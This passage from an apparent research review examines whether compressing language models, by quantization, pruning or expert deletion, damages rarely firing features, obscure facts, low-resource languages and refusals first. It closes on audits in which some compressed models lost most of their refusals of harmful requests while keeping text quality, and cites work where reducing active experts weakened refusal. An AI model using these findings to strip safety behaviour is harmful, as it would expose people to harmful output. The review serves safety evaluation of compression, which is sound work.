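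The survival percentages depend on the cut-off. For Pythia at six bits, survival would be 80.1% with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44.4% with one of 0.95. The percentages depend even more on the layer. In Pythia's layer 2, 99.95% of features survived six-bit rounding and 94.7% survived five-bit rounding, compared with 62.4% and 38.0% in layer 4. Duan takes this as a sign that the pattern isn't specific to one layer, but the amount of damage clearly differs between layers. Part of the difference could come from the two SAEs, and the rest probably reflects errors that build up from layer to layer.

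### Better perplexity, worse features

Seven-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity even though it degraded 18.7% of the model's features. Duan found the improvement in five different samples of text, always between 6.3% and 6.7%. Duan also checked the size of the weight errors, which lay between those at six and eight bits, as expected, so the quantizer seems to have worked properly.

Duan also repeated the perplexity test with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, because the main test had cut the text into short blocks. Perplexity still improved by 6.5% at seven bits, and it now also improved by 3.5% at six bits, where about half the features had failed to survive.

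Gemma's improvement in perplexity calls for caution because the unquantized model predicted text so poorly. This concern doesn't apply to the feature damage. The unquantized model's perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 with overlapping windows. In the transfer study, a Gemma with half its weights removed had a loss of 3.125, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 23, though on different text. The unquantized model may therefore not have been running in its normal state, and a small disturbance could have helped it by accident. Duan suggests that rounding may act as mild regularization (a constraint that prevents overfitting) but doesn't establish this. In Pythia, perplexity got worse with every bit removed.

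The more modest claim, that perplexity can stay nearly flat while many features change, doesn't depend on the improvement. Pythia's perplexity rose by only 2.3% at seven bits, although 13.7% of its features had degraded.

This can happen when other parts of the network compensate. Gupta and colleagues rounded ten attention heads of Pythia-410M to four bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct support for the right answer fell by 1.70 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), but the answer's final lead fell by only 0.54.

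*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) compared which questions a model got right before and after quantization. It found that behaviour diverged under moderate quantization even when overall performance looked intact. Neither result shows which features were responsible.

### Rounding and pruning damage the same features

Duan also pruned both models by magnitude until their perplexity roughly matched that of the six-bit versions, which took 17.5% sparsity in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma. In Pythia, 39.0% of features failed to survive pruning, close to the 37.6% that failed to survive rounding. In Gemma, the figures were 61.4% for pruning and 48.7% for rounding, though the pruned model also had slightly worse perplexity than the six-bit one.

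The two methods mostly damaged the same features. Duan measured this with the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features that failed under both methods by the number that failed under at least one. The overlap was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. If the two sets of failures had been unrelated, it would have been about 0.24 in Pythia and 0.37 in Gemma.

Nearly every Gemma feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. Because pruning caused many more failures, the overlap could be at most 48.7 / 61.4, or 0.793, and the measured value was 0.792. In Pythia, about 94% of the features that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. Damage scores under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.98 in both models.

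This makes it unlikely that the damage depends mainly on which weights a method changes. The vulnerability must come from the features themselves or from how the SAE detects them. For example, a feature whose typical value is just above the SAE's firing threshold would switch on and off under any kind of error.

*Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for whole texts. The study compared three- and four-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and different methods' errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82. The size of the original model's residual activations helped predict which texts would have larger errors. The study did not measure individual features, but it covered far larger models and more realistic quantizers than Duan's.

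### The signal-strength account

According to Duan, a feature survives if its activation is large compared with the error that compression adds. In a simplified model of this, a feature fires on a share *f* of tokens, always at strength *a*, and is zero elsewhere. Compression adds a random error with standard deviation σ whenever the feature fires.

The variance of the original values is $a^2 f(1-f)$. The error adds $f\sigma^2$ to the variance of the compressed values but leaves the covariance between the two sets unchanged. The correlation is therefore

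$$c = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 f(1-f)}{a^2 f(1-f) + f\sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{a^2(1-f)}}}$$

For a feature that fires on a small share of tokens, 1 − *f* is close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of *a* to σ. The feature stays above 0.9 if its strength is at least 2.1 times the error, and falls below 0.5 if that ratio is less than 0.58.

Three of Duan's findings fit this well. Peak activation was the best single predictor of survival. The decline with fewer bits was gradual, as expected if features vary widely in strength. Two different compression methods also put the same features at risk, because a weak signal is vulnerable to any error.

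The account is less accurate about how fast the damage should grow. Each bit removed about doubles the rounding step, and Duan's measurements of the weights confirm that the typical error roughly doubled each time, so the noise in the features should have doubled too. Gemma's median correlations were 0.971, 0.950, 0.903, 0.778 and 0.451 from eight bits down to four. Solving the formula for σ/*a* (and ignoring the small effect of *f*) gives noise of about 25%, 33%, 48%, 81% and 198% of the feature's strength. The noise therefore grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 per bit from eight bits to five, and by about 2.5 from five to four.

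It isn't clear why the early growth was so slow. The last jump may mean that something other than added noise is the main cause at four bits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which quantization fails. In the first, the model's computations keep their form but lose precision. In the second, which appears at lower precision, essential components stop working. Signal strength is a natural explanation for the first kind of failure, but even a strong feature wouldn't survive if the component that computes it stopped working.

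The simplified model also leaves out false alarms, where error makes a feature fire on tokens where it should be silent. False alarms lower Duan's score most for rare features. Suppose error switches a feature on, at its usual strength, on one in 1,000 of the tokens where it should be silent. A feature that normally fires on 5% of tokens would still score 0.99, but one that normally fires on 0.1% would have as many false alarms as correct firings and score about 0.71. The SAE's firing threshold presumably prevents most false alarms.

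### Are rarer features safer?

Duan sorted features into ten equal groups by firing rate. In both models, under rounding and pruning alike, the share of features that did not survive rose with firing rate. This is the opposite of what premise (2) predicts, and it matches the direction of the result from retrained dictionaries.

Duan also tried to separate rarity from a feature's other properties, using a logistic regression to predict survival at six bits from the feature's rarity, mean activation, peak activation and concentration in the original model. The predictions were accurate, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 on held-out features. Rarity had the largest coefficient, 4.52 in Pythia and 17.84 in Gemma, and the positive sign means that rarer features survived better when the other three statistics were equal.

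Duan warns against treating rarity as the main cause, because the predictors are correlated and rarity alone had only a modest effect. The cautious claim is that, with the other variables held fixed, rarer features are no more fragile and, if anything, survive better. The evidence that they survive better is weak, for two reasons.

The first reason is that one predictor is redundant. Concentration is the peak divided by the mean, so on a logarithmic scale it is just the difference between two of the other predictors:

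$$\log(\text{concentration}) = \log(\text{peak}) - \log(\text{mean})$$

We could add the same number to the coefficients of concentration and mean, subtract it from the coefficient of peak, and get the same predictions. The data therefore can't determine these three coefficients separately. The regression produces a single solution only because it penalizes large coefficients.

The second reason matters more. The mean covers all tokens, including those on which the feature is silent, so it equals the firing rate times the average strength when the feature fires. If two features have the same mean, the rarer one *must* be stronger when it fires. Two invented features show what follows, using the simplified formula with an error of σ = 2:

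| | Share of tokens | Strength when firing | Mean over all tokens | Correlation after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature | 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Rare feature | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.995 |

The rare feature survives easily and the common one doesn't, even though they have the same mean, because the rare feature is stronger when it fires. If we give it a strength of 2, like the common feature, its correlation drops to 0.71, almost the same as the common one's. In a regression that holds the mean fixed, the difference would wrongly appear to be an effect of rarity.

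Duan's published coefficients can be rearranged to give a more useful quantity, the effect of rarity when the *strength when firing* is fixed. If rarity is the negative logarithm of the firing rate, this effect is the rarity coefficient, minus the mean coefficient, plus the concentration coefficient. The redundancy doesn't affect this combination.

| | Rarity | Mean | Concentration | Rarity at fixed strength |
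|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4.52 | 2.72 | −1.67 | 0.13 |
| Gemma | 17.84 | 9.79 | −8.16 | −0.11 |

The apparent benefit of rarity almost disappears in both models. This calculation is rough, because each coefficient refers to one standard deviation of its predictor, and the predictors' standard deviations may differ. Such a close cancellation may be partly luck, but we would expect it if a feature's survival depends on its strength and rarity has no effect of its own.

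This objection doesn't apply to the comparison of the ten groups, which doesn't adjust for anything. That comparison is also the most relevant to premise (2), which is about whether rare features break first, whatever the reason. If rare features tend to be stronger when they fire, they are safer in practice, even if rarity isn't the cause. The correlation score does slightly penalize very common features. By the formula, a feature that fires on half of all tokens needs a strength of 2.9 times the error to survive, compared with 2.1 for a rare one. The penalty is negligible for features that fire on a few percent of tokens, so it probably explains only a little of the trend.

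### The rarest features were left out

The biggest limitation is that Duan excluded features that fire on fewer than one token in 1,000. This cut-off removed 56% of Gemma's 16,384 features and 83% of Pythia's 32,768, leaving 7,144 and 5,688. Some of the excluded features may never fire on any text, but others are the rarely firing features that the hypothesis is about.

Some cut-off is reasonable, because a correlation based on a few firings would be unreliable. At the threshold, a feature fires about 500 times in the Gemma sample and 200 times in the Pythia sample. The refusal feature in the earlier example, which fires on one token in 10,000, would fire about 50 times in the Gemma sample, so Duan would have excluded it.

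A refusal feature might fire even less often than Duan's "rare" features, because the sample was Wikipedia text, which contains hardly any harmful requests. Neither model was a safety-trained chat version, so some refusal features may not have existed in a usable form. Duan's "rare" features are therefore only moderately rare, and extending the trend to refusal features is a guess.

This problem is fairly easy to solve with a fixed dictionary because no SAE needs retraining. A researcher could run a chat model and its compressed copy on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. Features that almost never fire on Wikipedia would then fire often enough for a reliable correlation, and the researcher could still sort them by how often they fire on ordinary text.

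Duan also tested no methods that use calibration text, such as Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ and AWQ. The theory of perturbation energy predicts a bias towards common features only for these methods, so it remains open whether they damage rare features more. Duan's result is evidence against the idea that rare features have small weights, because both of the tested methods should then have damaged rare features more.

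### When interventions fail but averages look sound

Gupte and colleagues tested activation-aware pruning with fixed SAEs. They pruned Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to 50% sparsity with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, using 128 samples of web text for calibration. Some of their scores measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations on average, and the rest measure whether deleting particular features still has the intended effect.

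One of the deletion tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut, such as guessing someone's profession from their gender. The researchers delete the features for gender and score how much of the shortcut disappears, where 1 means all of it.

The other test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether a deletion is selective. Suppose deleting the features for book reviews lowers a book classifier's accuracy by 30 points and two other classifiers' accuracy by 5 points and 1 point. The other two drops average 3 points, so the score is 30 minus 3, or 27 points (0.27).

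These are the results for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B:

| Score (higher is better) | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved by the reconstruction | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Variance explained | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

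After magnitude pruning, the first score fell by only 2.5%, while the two deletion scores fell by 57% and 79%. Looking only at the average would have made the SAE seem to still work. Gupte and colleagues point out that an average score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of features behaving wrongly, if the others compensate. However, the deletion scores were low to begin with, so the 79% loss is a drop of about three percentage points in selectivity.

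Even Wanda and SparseGPT lowered scores on the deletion tests by 21% to 39% in the middle layers, though the averages barely changed. Results were less consistent in other models. In Mistral 7B, where SAEs were available for only three layers, magnitude pruning left spurious correlation removal unchanged at 0.363 but cut the selectivity score from 0.050 to 0.021. In Pythia-70M, removal fell from 0.073 to 0.005, while selectivity fell only from 0.051 to 0.042.

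### The order of the methods

The theory says that SparseGPT should do the least harm, followed by Wanda and then magnitude pruning. Gupte and colleagues measured the perturbation energy directly in Gemma 2 2B, and it followed that order:

| Layers | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 57.4 | 31.9 | 26.7 |
| Middle (9–17) | 47.1 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| Late (18–25) | 53.7 | 26.5 | 25.0 |

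Perturbation energy explains the large gap in SAE scores between magnitude pruning and the other two methods, but not the small gap between Wanda and SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning was usually worst by a wide margin. Wanda beat SparseGPT on eight of the nine scores when averaged over all layers of Gemma 2 2B, even though SparseGPT had the lower perturbation energy. One possible reason is that SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps, which could move the activations in ways that the old SAE handles badly.

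Gupte and colleagues write that their ordering holds without exception in all 26 layers, but their layer-by-layer results contain exceptions. In layer 22, for example, spurious correlation removal scored 0.442 after magnitude pruning, 0.385 after Wanda and 0.404 without pruning. Since the score rose after magnitude pruning removed half the weights, it is evidently noisy in single layers, and the averages over groups of layers are more trustworthy.

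### Weak middle layers

Averaged over all methods and scores, the middle layers degraded most at 25%, 40% and 50% sparsity. This pattern is clear with Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda, for example, reduced spurious correlation removal by 21% in the middle layers, 13% in the early layers and 4% in the late layers. The evidence is more mixed for magnitude pruning, where spurious correlation removal fell most in the middle layers, but the late layers lost slightly more of their explained variance (13% against 11%) and of their selectivity (83% against 79%).

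The middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy of the three groups, so their damage doesn't come from pruning in those layers. Gupte and colleagues suggest that errors from the early layers build up in the residual stream and reach the middle layers. Duan's results from two layers of Pythia fit this, since far more features survived in the earlier layer. Accumulated error doesn't explain why late layers often recover, though, and Gupte and colleagues say they have no theoretical account of the pattern.

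To test a practical consequence, they pruned 20% of the weights in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, increased the share steadily up to the middle layers, and kept it at 60% from there on. Compared with pruning every layer by 50%, this lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. This suggests that errors in early layers harm the whole model, although both versions still predicted text poorly.

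The position of a feature in the network could therefore matter more than how often it fires. Researchers often find the refusal direction in the middle of a model, which would place it among the layers where old SAEs lose the most. But Gupte and colleagues don't break down their results by firing rate, and the concepts they tested, such as gender, profession and product category, are common in ordinary text. They show that Wanda and SparseGPT weaken some features' effects while leaving average scores almost intact. They could sort their existing features by firing rate to check whether rare ones account for more than their share of that loss.

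## Rare knowledge whose frequency is known

The feature studies covered only moderately rare features, and neither tested behaviour that a user would notice. Researchers can also test premise (2) by taking knowledge whose rarity they can measure or estimate, such as a disease with few training pictures or a fact about an obscure person, and checking whether compression removes it first. The results of these tests support the rare-firing hypothesis more than the feature studies do, although they concern a different kind of rarity.

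### Pictures that pruned networks get wrong

The oldest evidence comes from image classifiers. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 classifiers from scratch without pruning, and another 30 at each of several levels of magnitude pruning up to 90% sparsity. For each test picture, they compared the most common label from the unpruned networks with that from the pruned ones, and singled out the pictures where the two differed. They used 30 networks because the label for a hard picture can change from one training run to the next.

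On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes, 90% pruning lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6% but changed the most common label for 5,136 pictures, about a tenth of the total. In 637 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were larger than the gains.

Most of these pictures were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of a sample of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues also had 85 people describe 1,230 pictures without knowing which ones the networks disagreed on. The participants found a wrong or inadequate official label on 20% of the pictures the networks disagreed on and 9% of the others. They judged that 44% of the first group required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the second. Blur and similar defects were about equally common in both groups.

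This is better evidence about ambiguous pictures than about rare ones. Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training pictures, and many networks will score two labels almost equally for a photograph of a canoe with a paddle in it. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet it produced 2,019 disagreement pictures, more than the 1,819 from 30% pruning. Many of those pictures were probably so close to a tie that 30 new training runs would have changed the label without any compression. Still, about 3,000 more pictures changed at 90% sparsity, probably because of the pruning.

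Later work looked at groups under-represented in the data. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which compression increased errors on such groups, and two in which moderately quantized models became fairer.

Medical imaging gives a cleaner test because the number of training images per disease is known. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that rarer diseases generally lost accuracy earlier, and lost more of it, across all the datasets, networks and pruning methods tested, though some individual diseases were exceptions. The study's explanation is that a network trained on many images of a common disease learns several ways of recognising it, while recognition of a rare disease depends on fewer pathways, so pruning is more likely to remove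 an important one.

### Memorised text and the curvature of the loss

For language models, the closest thing to a mechanism comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They studied how steeply the loss rises when someone changes the weights. A trained model sits near a low point of the loss, where the slope is about zero. If we move the weights a small distance δ in some direction, the loss rises by roughly

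$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\delta^2$$

where *h* is the curvature in that direction. High curvature means that even a small change is costly, while a direction with low curvature is "flat".

Earlier research had found that memorised examples have *high* curvature. A model can recite a passage word for word only if some of its weights are set precisely, so a small change to them ruins the recitation. But each passage depends on its own directions in weight space, so a direction that matters greatly for one passage and not at all for the rest has low curvature when averaged over many examples.

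An invented example shows how large the reversal can be, using a shift of δ = 0.3:

| | Direction needed for one memorised passage | Direction that all examples use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples that depend on it | 1 in 1,000 | All |
| Curvature on those examples | 100 | 1 |
| Average curvature | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rise in loss on an affected example | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Average rise in loss | 0.0045 | 0.045 |

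A rise of 4.5 in loss makes the right token about 90 times less probable, so the model can no longer recite the passage. But damaging the first direction raises the average loss only a tenth as much as damaging the second. A compression method that tries to keep the average loss low would therefore damage the first direction rather than the second. This is premise (2) restated for directions in the weights instead of features.

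Measuring curvature exactly is impractical, because it takes one number for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For a weight matrix with input vector *a*, and with *g* as the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, it is

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$$

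The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. *A* is the matrix of averaged input products called *C* in the perturbation energy. *G* describes how much the loss depends on each output, which the perturbation energy leaves out.

The approximation makes curvature easy to compute. If a principal direction of the inputs has a mean square of 0.01 and a principal direction of the gradients has a mean square of 2, the part of the weight matrix that connects them has a curvature of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A connection therefore looks flat if its input is usually small, if the loss seldom depends on its output, or both.

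Merullo and colleagues computed these averages over about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public. They then compared ordinary text with passages the model could recite. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

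Next they deleted the flat directions from two of the feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping just enough to preserve 60% of the total curvature. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on particular abilities varied widely:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
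| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one math word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260.

Accuracy also fell more for rarer kinds of fact. It hardly changed for countries' largest cities but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. The ranking by frequency is rough, because Merullo and colleagues inferred it from how an older model represented each kind of fact.

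This edit changes only three layers and doesn't make the matrices any smaller, and no one deploys it as a compression method. Merullo and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold partly by checking how well each choice suppressed recitation, so the collapse of recitation is partly a result of that choice. But the edit also worked on text they hadn't used to make the choice. It cut exact recitation of famous quotations to 16%, whereas a rival method that learns from a list of passages to forget left 60% of the quotations intact.

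The losses in fact recall and arithmetic are more informative, because nobody tuned the edit to cause them. The arithmetic loss is harder to attribute to rarity, since simple sums aren't obviously rare in training text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may depend on narrow, precise structures, which would look flat on average however often the model saw sums in training. SparseGPT, which uses the input averages *A* but not *G*, should have a similar bias against narrowly used directions. The bias is probably weaker, because SparseGPT deletes single weights and adjusts the rest to preserve the output.

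### Facts that few models know

Two 2026 studies tested how compression methods closer to those used in practice affect obscure facts, and their results seem to conflict. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* rounded the activations of four models to four bits and asked each model 2,000 trivia questions. To estimate how firmly a model had stored a fact, the study counted how many of the other three models could answer the question before compression.

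In three of the models, rounding removed 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model gave, but only 6–9% of those that all the others gave. The gap was narrower in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, at 43% against 19%. Also rounding the weights to four bits didn't change the study's conclusions.

When only one model gets a question right, its answer may have been a low-confidence lucky guess. To check this, the study also measured the probability each model gave to the right answer. Among questions with similar confidence, rounding still removed 38–56% of the answers that no other model got right and 9–12% of those that all three others got right. In a regression that included confidence, each additional model that answered correctly multiplied the odds of losing the answer by 0.46, so the odds with all three others correct were about a tenth of the odds with none (0.46³). Confidence only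 moderately predicted whether an answer was right, so luck could still explain part of the gap.

The vulnerability seems to come from the facts themselves rather than the compression method. Randomising the sign of every rounding error in Llama 3.2 3B while keeping its size removed 242 of the model's 777 correct answers, compared with 227 under real rounding. Ordinary random noise removed far more answers, but again mostly those that few models got right. This resembles Duan's finding that rounding and pruning damage the same features.

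Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a different measure of obscurity. They tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters under 11 compression methods on the PopQA question set. They divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people had viewed the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. In 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, the least popular third kept a larger share of its original accuracy than the most popular third. The same was true in 82 of 105 combinations on a second question set, Head-to-Tail.

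The differences were small under most four-bit methods but large under pruning. With half the weights deleted in a fixed pattern, the share of original accuracy retained was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for the least popular third of facts than for the model overall. Popular facts still had the highest absolute accuracy under most settings.

Guessing may explain much of this. PopQA counts a reply as correct if it contains an accepted answer, and a model can often guess someone's country or occupation from the name alone. If guesses survive compression better than stored facts, the obscure group will look robust because guesses make up more of its correct answers. In the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 26% overall and about 30 points higher for popular subjects than for the others, which implies roughly 46% for popular subjects and 16% for obscure ones. The other numbers in this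 table are invented:

| | Popular subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before compression | 46% | 16% |
| Part that comes from guessing | 8 points | 8 points |
| Share of real knowledge destroyed | 30% | 40% |
| Accuracy after compression | 34.6% | 12.8% |
| Share of accuracy kept | 75% | 80% |

In this example, compression damages obscure knowledge more but appears to damage it less. If compression destroyed all the real knowledge and left only the guesses, the model would appear to keep 17% of common knowledge and 50% of obscure knowledge, a gap of 33 points. Wu and colleagues found similar gaps. When they deleted whole layers by one method, the gap grew to between 42 and 53 points, depending on the model, then narrowed at the strongest setting. We would expect this pattern if compression destroyed knowledge first and the ability to guess later, but the study didn't test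 for guessing.

Counting how many other models know an answer largely avoids this problem, because other models could make the same easy guess. It also comes closer to measuring how well models learn a fact, whereas page views measure public interest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that compression removes weakly stored facts first, but doesn't show that it removes facts about obscure subjects first.

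### Languages with little training data

Languages differ enormously in how much training text they have, so comparing them provides another test. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) compressed models of under 4 billion parameters to three bits with GPTQ. Perplexity rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

Model size also matters. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) tested five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 55 language pairs. The larger models lost little quality on most pairs, even at low precision. Models of under 10 billion parameters got clearly worse, especially in low-resource languages (those with little training text). Some models had learned Indian languages that their developers don't officially support, and quantization sometimes eliminated their ability to translate those languages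 into English.

*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no such gap. It used a different family of quantization formats from Thomas, so storing weights with fewer bits does not always cause the gap.

The choice of calibration text seems to be part of the cause. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) quantized Llama 3.1 8B with calibration sets in different languages, and a multilingual set gave the lowest average perplexity over ten languages. This fits the theory of perturbation energy and suggests that languages outside the calibration set suffer partly because the method never measures the features they use, not only because those features are fragile. For example, a feature for Tamil grammar would almost never fire on an English calibration set but could fire on nearly every token of a Tamil conversation.

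Thomas also tried to repair the damage with a small correction for each language, which added 0.12% to the number of parameters. This reversed 70–83% of the increase in perplexity for languages with non-Latin scripts, but recovered only 17–28% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test. Fluency was evidently much easier to restore than the ability to answer questions.

### Deleting the experts that a model seldom uses

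Rarity is easy to measure in mixture-of-experts models, because researchers can count how often the router chooses each expert to process a token. According to *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, usage stays very uneven even though developers train these models to balance it across experts. *PRIME* (2026) found that 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were almost never active on its calibration set.

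One way to shrink a mixture-of-experts model is to delete its least-used experts. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, that experts the router rarely selects may be removable without much loss. This seems to work at moderate levels of pruning. *FN-Prune* (2026) cites earlier work in which an expert's frequency of use predicted fairly well how much its removal would hurt performance.

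Deleting half the experts gives a different picture. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PreMoE*, removed 128 of the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1, choosing them in several ways. These are the scores on tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and programming:

| Experts deleted | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| Least-used half | 88.8 | 33.3 | 5.9 |
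| Random half | 54.0 | 39.9 | 27.4 |
| Half with the lowest "utility" | 97.6 | 72.2 | 66.4 |

In one model, deleting the least-used experts hurt performance on programming and science more than deleting experts at random. Pei and colleagues counted usage separately for each subject, so these experts were rarely used even on programming text, but programming still depended on them. In the other two models they tested, deleting the least-used experts hurt programming less than random deletion, but still lowered the score by at least 15 points.

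The "utility" score explains the difference. It averages the router's preference for an expert over only the tokens where that preference is strong. In the programming sample, one expert came last of 256 by frequency, but the router ranked it first on 59% of the 8,382 tokens that used it. Another expert was active on 61,977 tokens but ranked first on only 92. Pruning by frequency deletes the first expert and keeps the second, while pruning by utility does the reverse.

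*REAP the Experts* (2025) introduces a score that removes frequency altogether. If $X_k$ is the set of tokens that use expert *k*, $g_k(x)$ the weight that the router gives the expert and $E_k(x)$ the expert's output, the score is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} g_k(x)\,\lVert E_k(x)\rVert$$

REAP averages only over the tokens that use an expert, so being rarely used doesn't lower an expert's score. Deleting half the experts in Kimi K2 left an average benchmark score of 0.624 with REAP and 0.056 with deletion by frequency. When about a quarter of the experts in Llama 4 Scout were deleted, deletion by frequency did slightly better than REAP (0.508 against 0.473), so rare experts aren't always the ones worth keeping.

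*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applied REAP to Qwen3-30B for multilingual business tasks. Deleting a quarter of the experts barely lowered scores outside text generation, but even with REAP, deleting half lowered scores on writing email templates by 25 points. The study recommends testing every language separately, because averages hide such failures.

These experiments show that a model can depend heavily on parts it seldom uses. But the deletion rule selects those parts because they are rare, so the experiments don't show that ordinary pruning or rounding damages them first.

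Studies that delete experts by frequency and then measure refusals are hard to find. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *SafeStart*, where they made models use fewer experts per token. In three of nine models, this significantly increased how often the model answered harmful requests that came with an instruction not to refuse, while general knowledge scores fell by less than two points. But their main method skips the experts that the router ranks lowest for the current token, which may be used often on other tokens. They also cite several studies in which removing a few experts disabled refusal, but those researchers chose the experts for their link to refusal.

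### Why rare facts can break while rare features survive

A fact that is rare in the training data gets few updates during training. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these updates as sparse and highly variable, while common facts get steady ones. The model can also often lower its loss by predicting a likely generic continuation instead of the rare correct answer. Both effects leave the fact weakly stored, so any disturbance can easily erase it.

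*QuantiBias* (2026) formalises this by treating each behaviour as a signal of some strength in the weights, and compression as a limited number of bits to divide among the signals. The best allocation gives no bits to signals below a threshold, which rises as the number of bits shrinks. If rarer behaviours have weaker signals, they disappear first, but a rare behaviour that was strongly learned would survive. The paper assumes that signal strength rises with how often training reinforces a behaviour, and acknowledges that this is a modelling claim.

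The rare features that survived in Duan's study were probably strong, and SAEs tend to miss features that are both rare and weak. The experts in DeepSeek-R1 show that a rarely used component can be decisive when the model uses it. By contrast, the items in the studies of facts seem to be both rare and weak.

The studies also cover very different ranges of rarity. An answer that appears 1,000 times in a trillion tokens of training text is a million times rarer than Duan's cut-off of one token in 1,000.

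Even an obscure fact may rely on common features, plus a particular set of weights that links, for example, a singer to her birthplace. Compression could break that link while leaving every feature intact. An SAE would then show no damage, even though the model names the wrong city.

It is unclear whether refusals are stored as weakly as rare facts. Safety training can reinforce them many thousands of times, so refusing a typical request for bomb-making instructions may be stored as firmly as a well-known fact. The evidence on rare knowledge gives more reason to worry about refusals that safety training seldom covers, such as those involving unusual kinds of harm or low-resource languages.

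## Refusal and uncertainty in compressed models: what the tests find

Compression doesn't consistently damage refusals before other abilities. Some quantized models lose most of their refusals but keep their text quality, many refuse about as often as before, and a few refuse more.

Two comparisons from 2024 started much of this research. *Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Junyuan Hong and colleagues, tested pruned and quantized models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, on several aspects of trustworthiness. *Beyond Perplexity*, by Zhichao Xu and colleagues, covered toxicity, social bias and dialect. According to *QuantiBias*, Xu's study showed that the safety of generated text can get worse while task accuracy holds. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, by Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), notes that Hong's study used a single metric for each aspect and Xu's tested only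 three quantization settings. Later audits mostly test quantization, and recent figures for refusals after ordinary pruning are hard to find.

### Copies that kept their quality but lost refusals

Kadadekar provides the strongest evidence that compression can reduce safety more than quality. He tested 51 combinations of model and format, made up of six baselines and 45 compressed copies. They cover six open models from four families, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. Forty use GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, at up to seven levels of precision. Five use AWQ and six use GPTQ, both at four bits.

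Kadadekar looked for compressed copies whose quality score, BERTScore, fell by no more than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10. BERTScore compares a model's text with a reference answer. Nine copies met both criteria, with refusals down by 12 to 68 percentage points. A tenth copy did not qualify because its BERTScore fell slightly too far. Q3_K_S and Q2_K are GGUF formats of roughly three and two bits.

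| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
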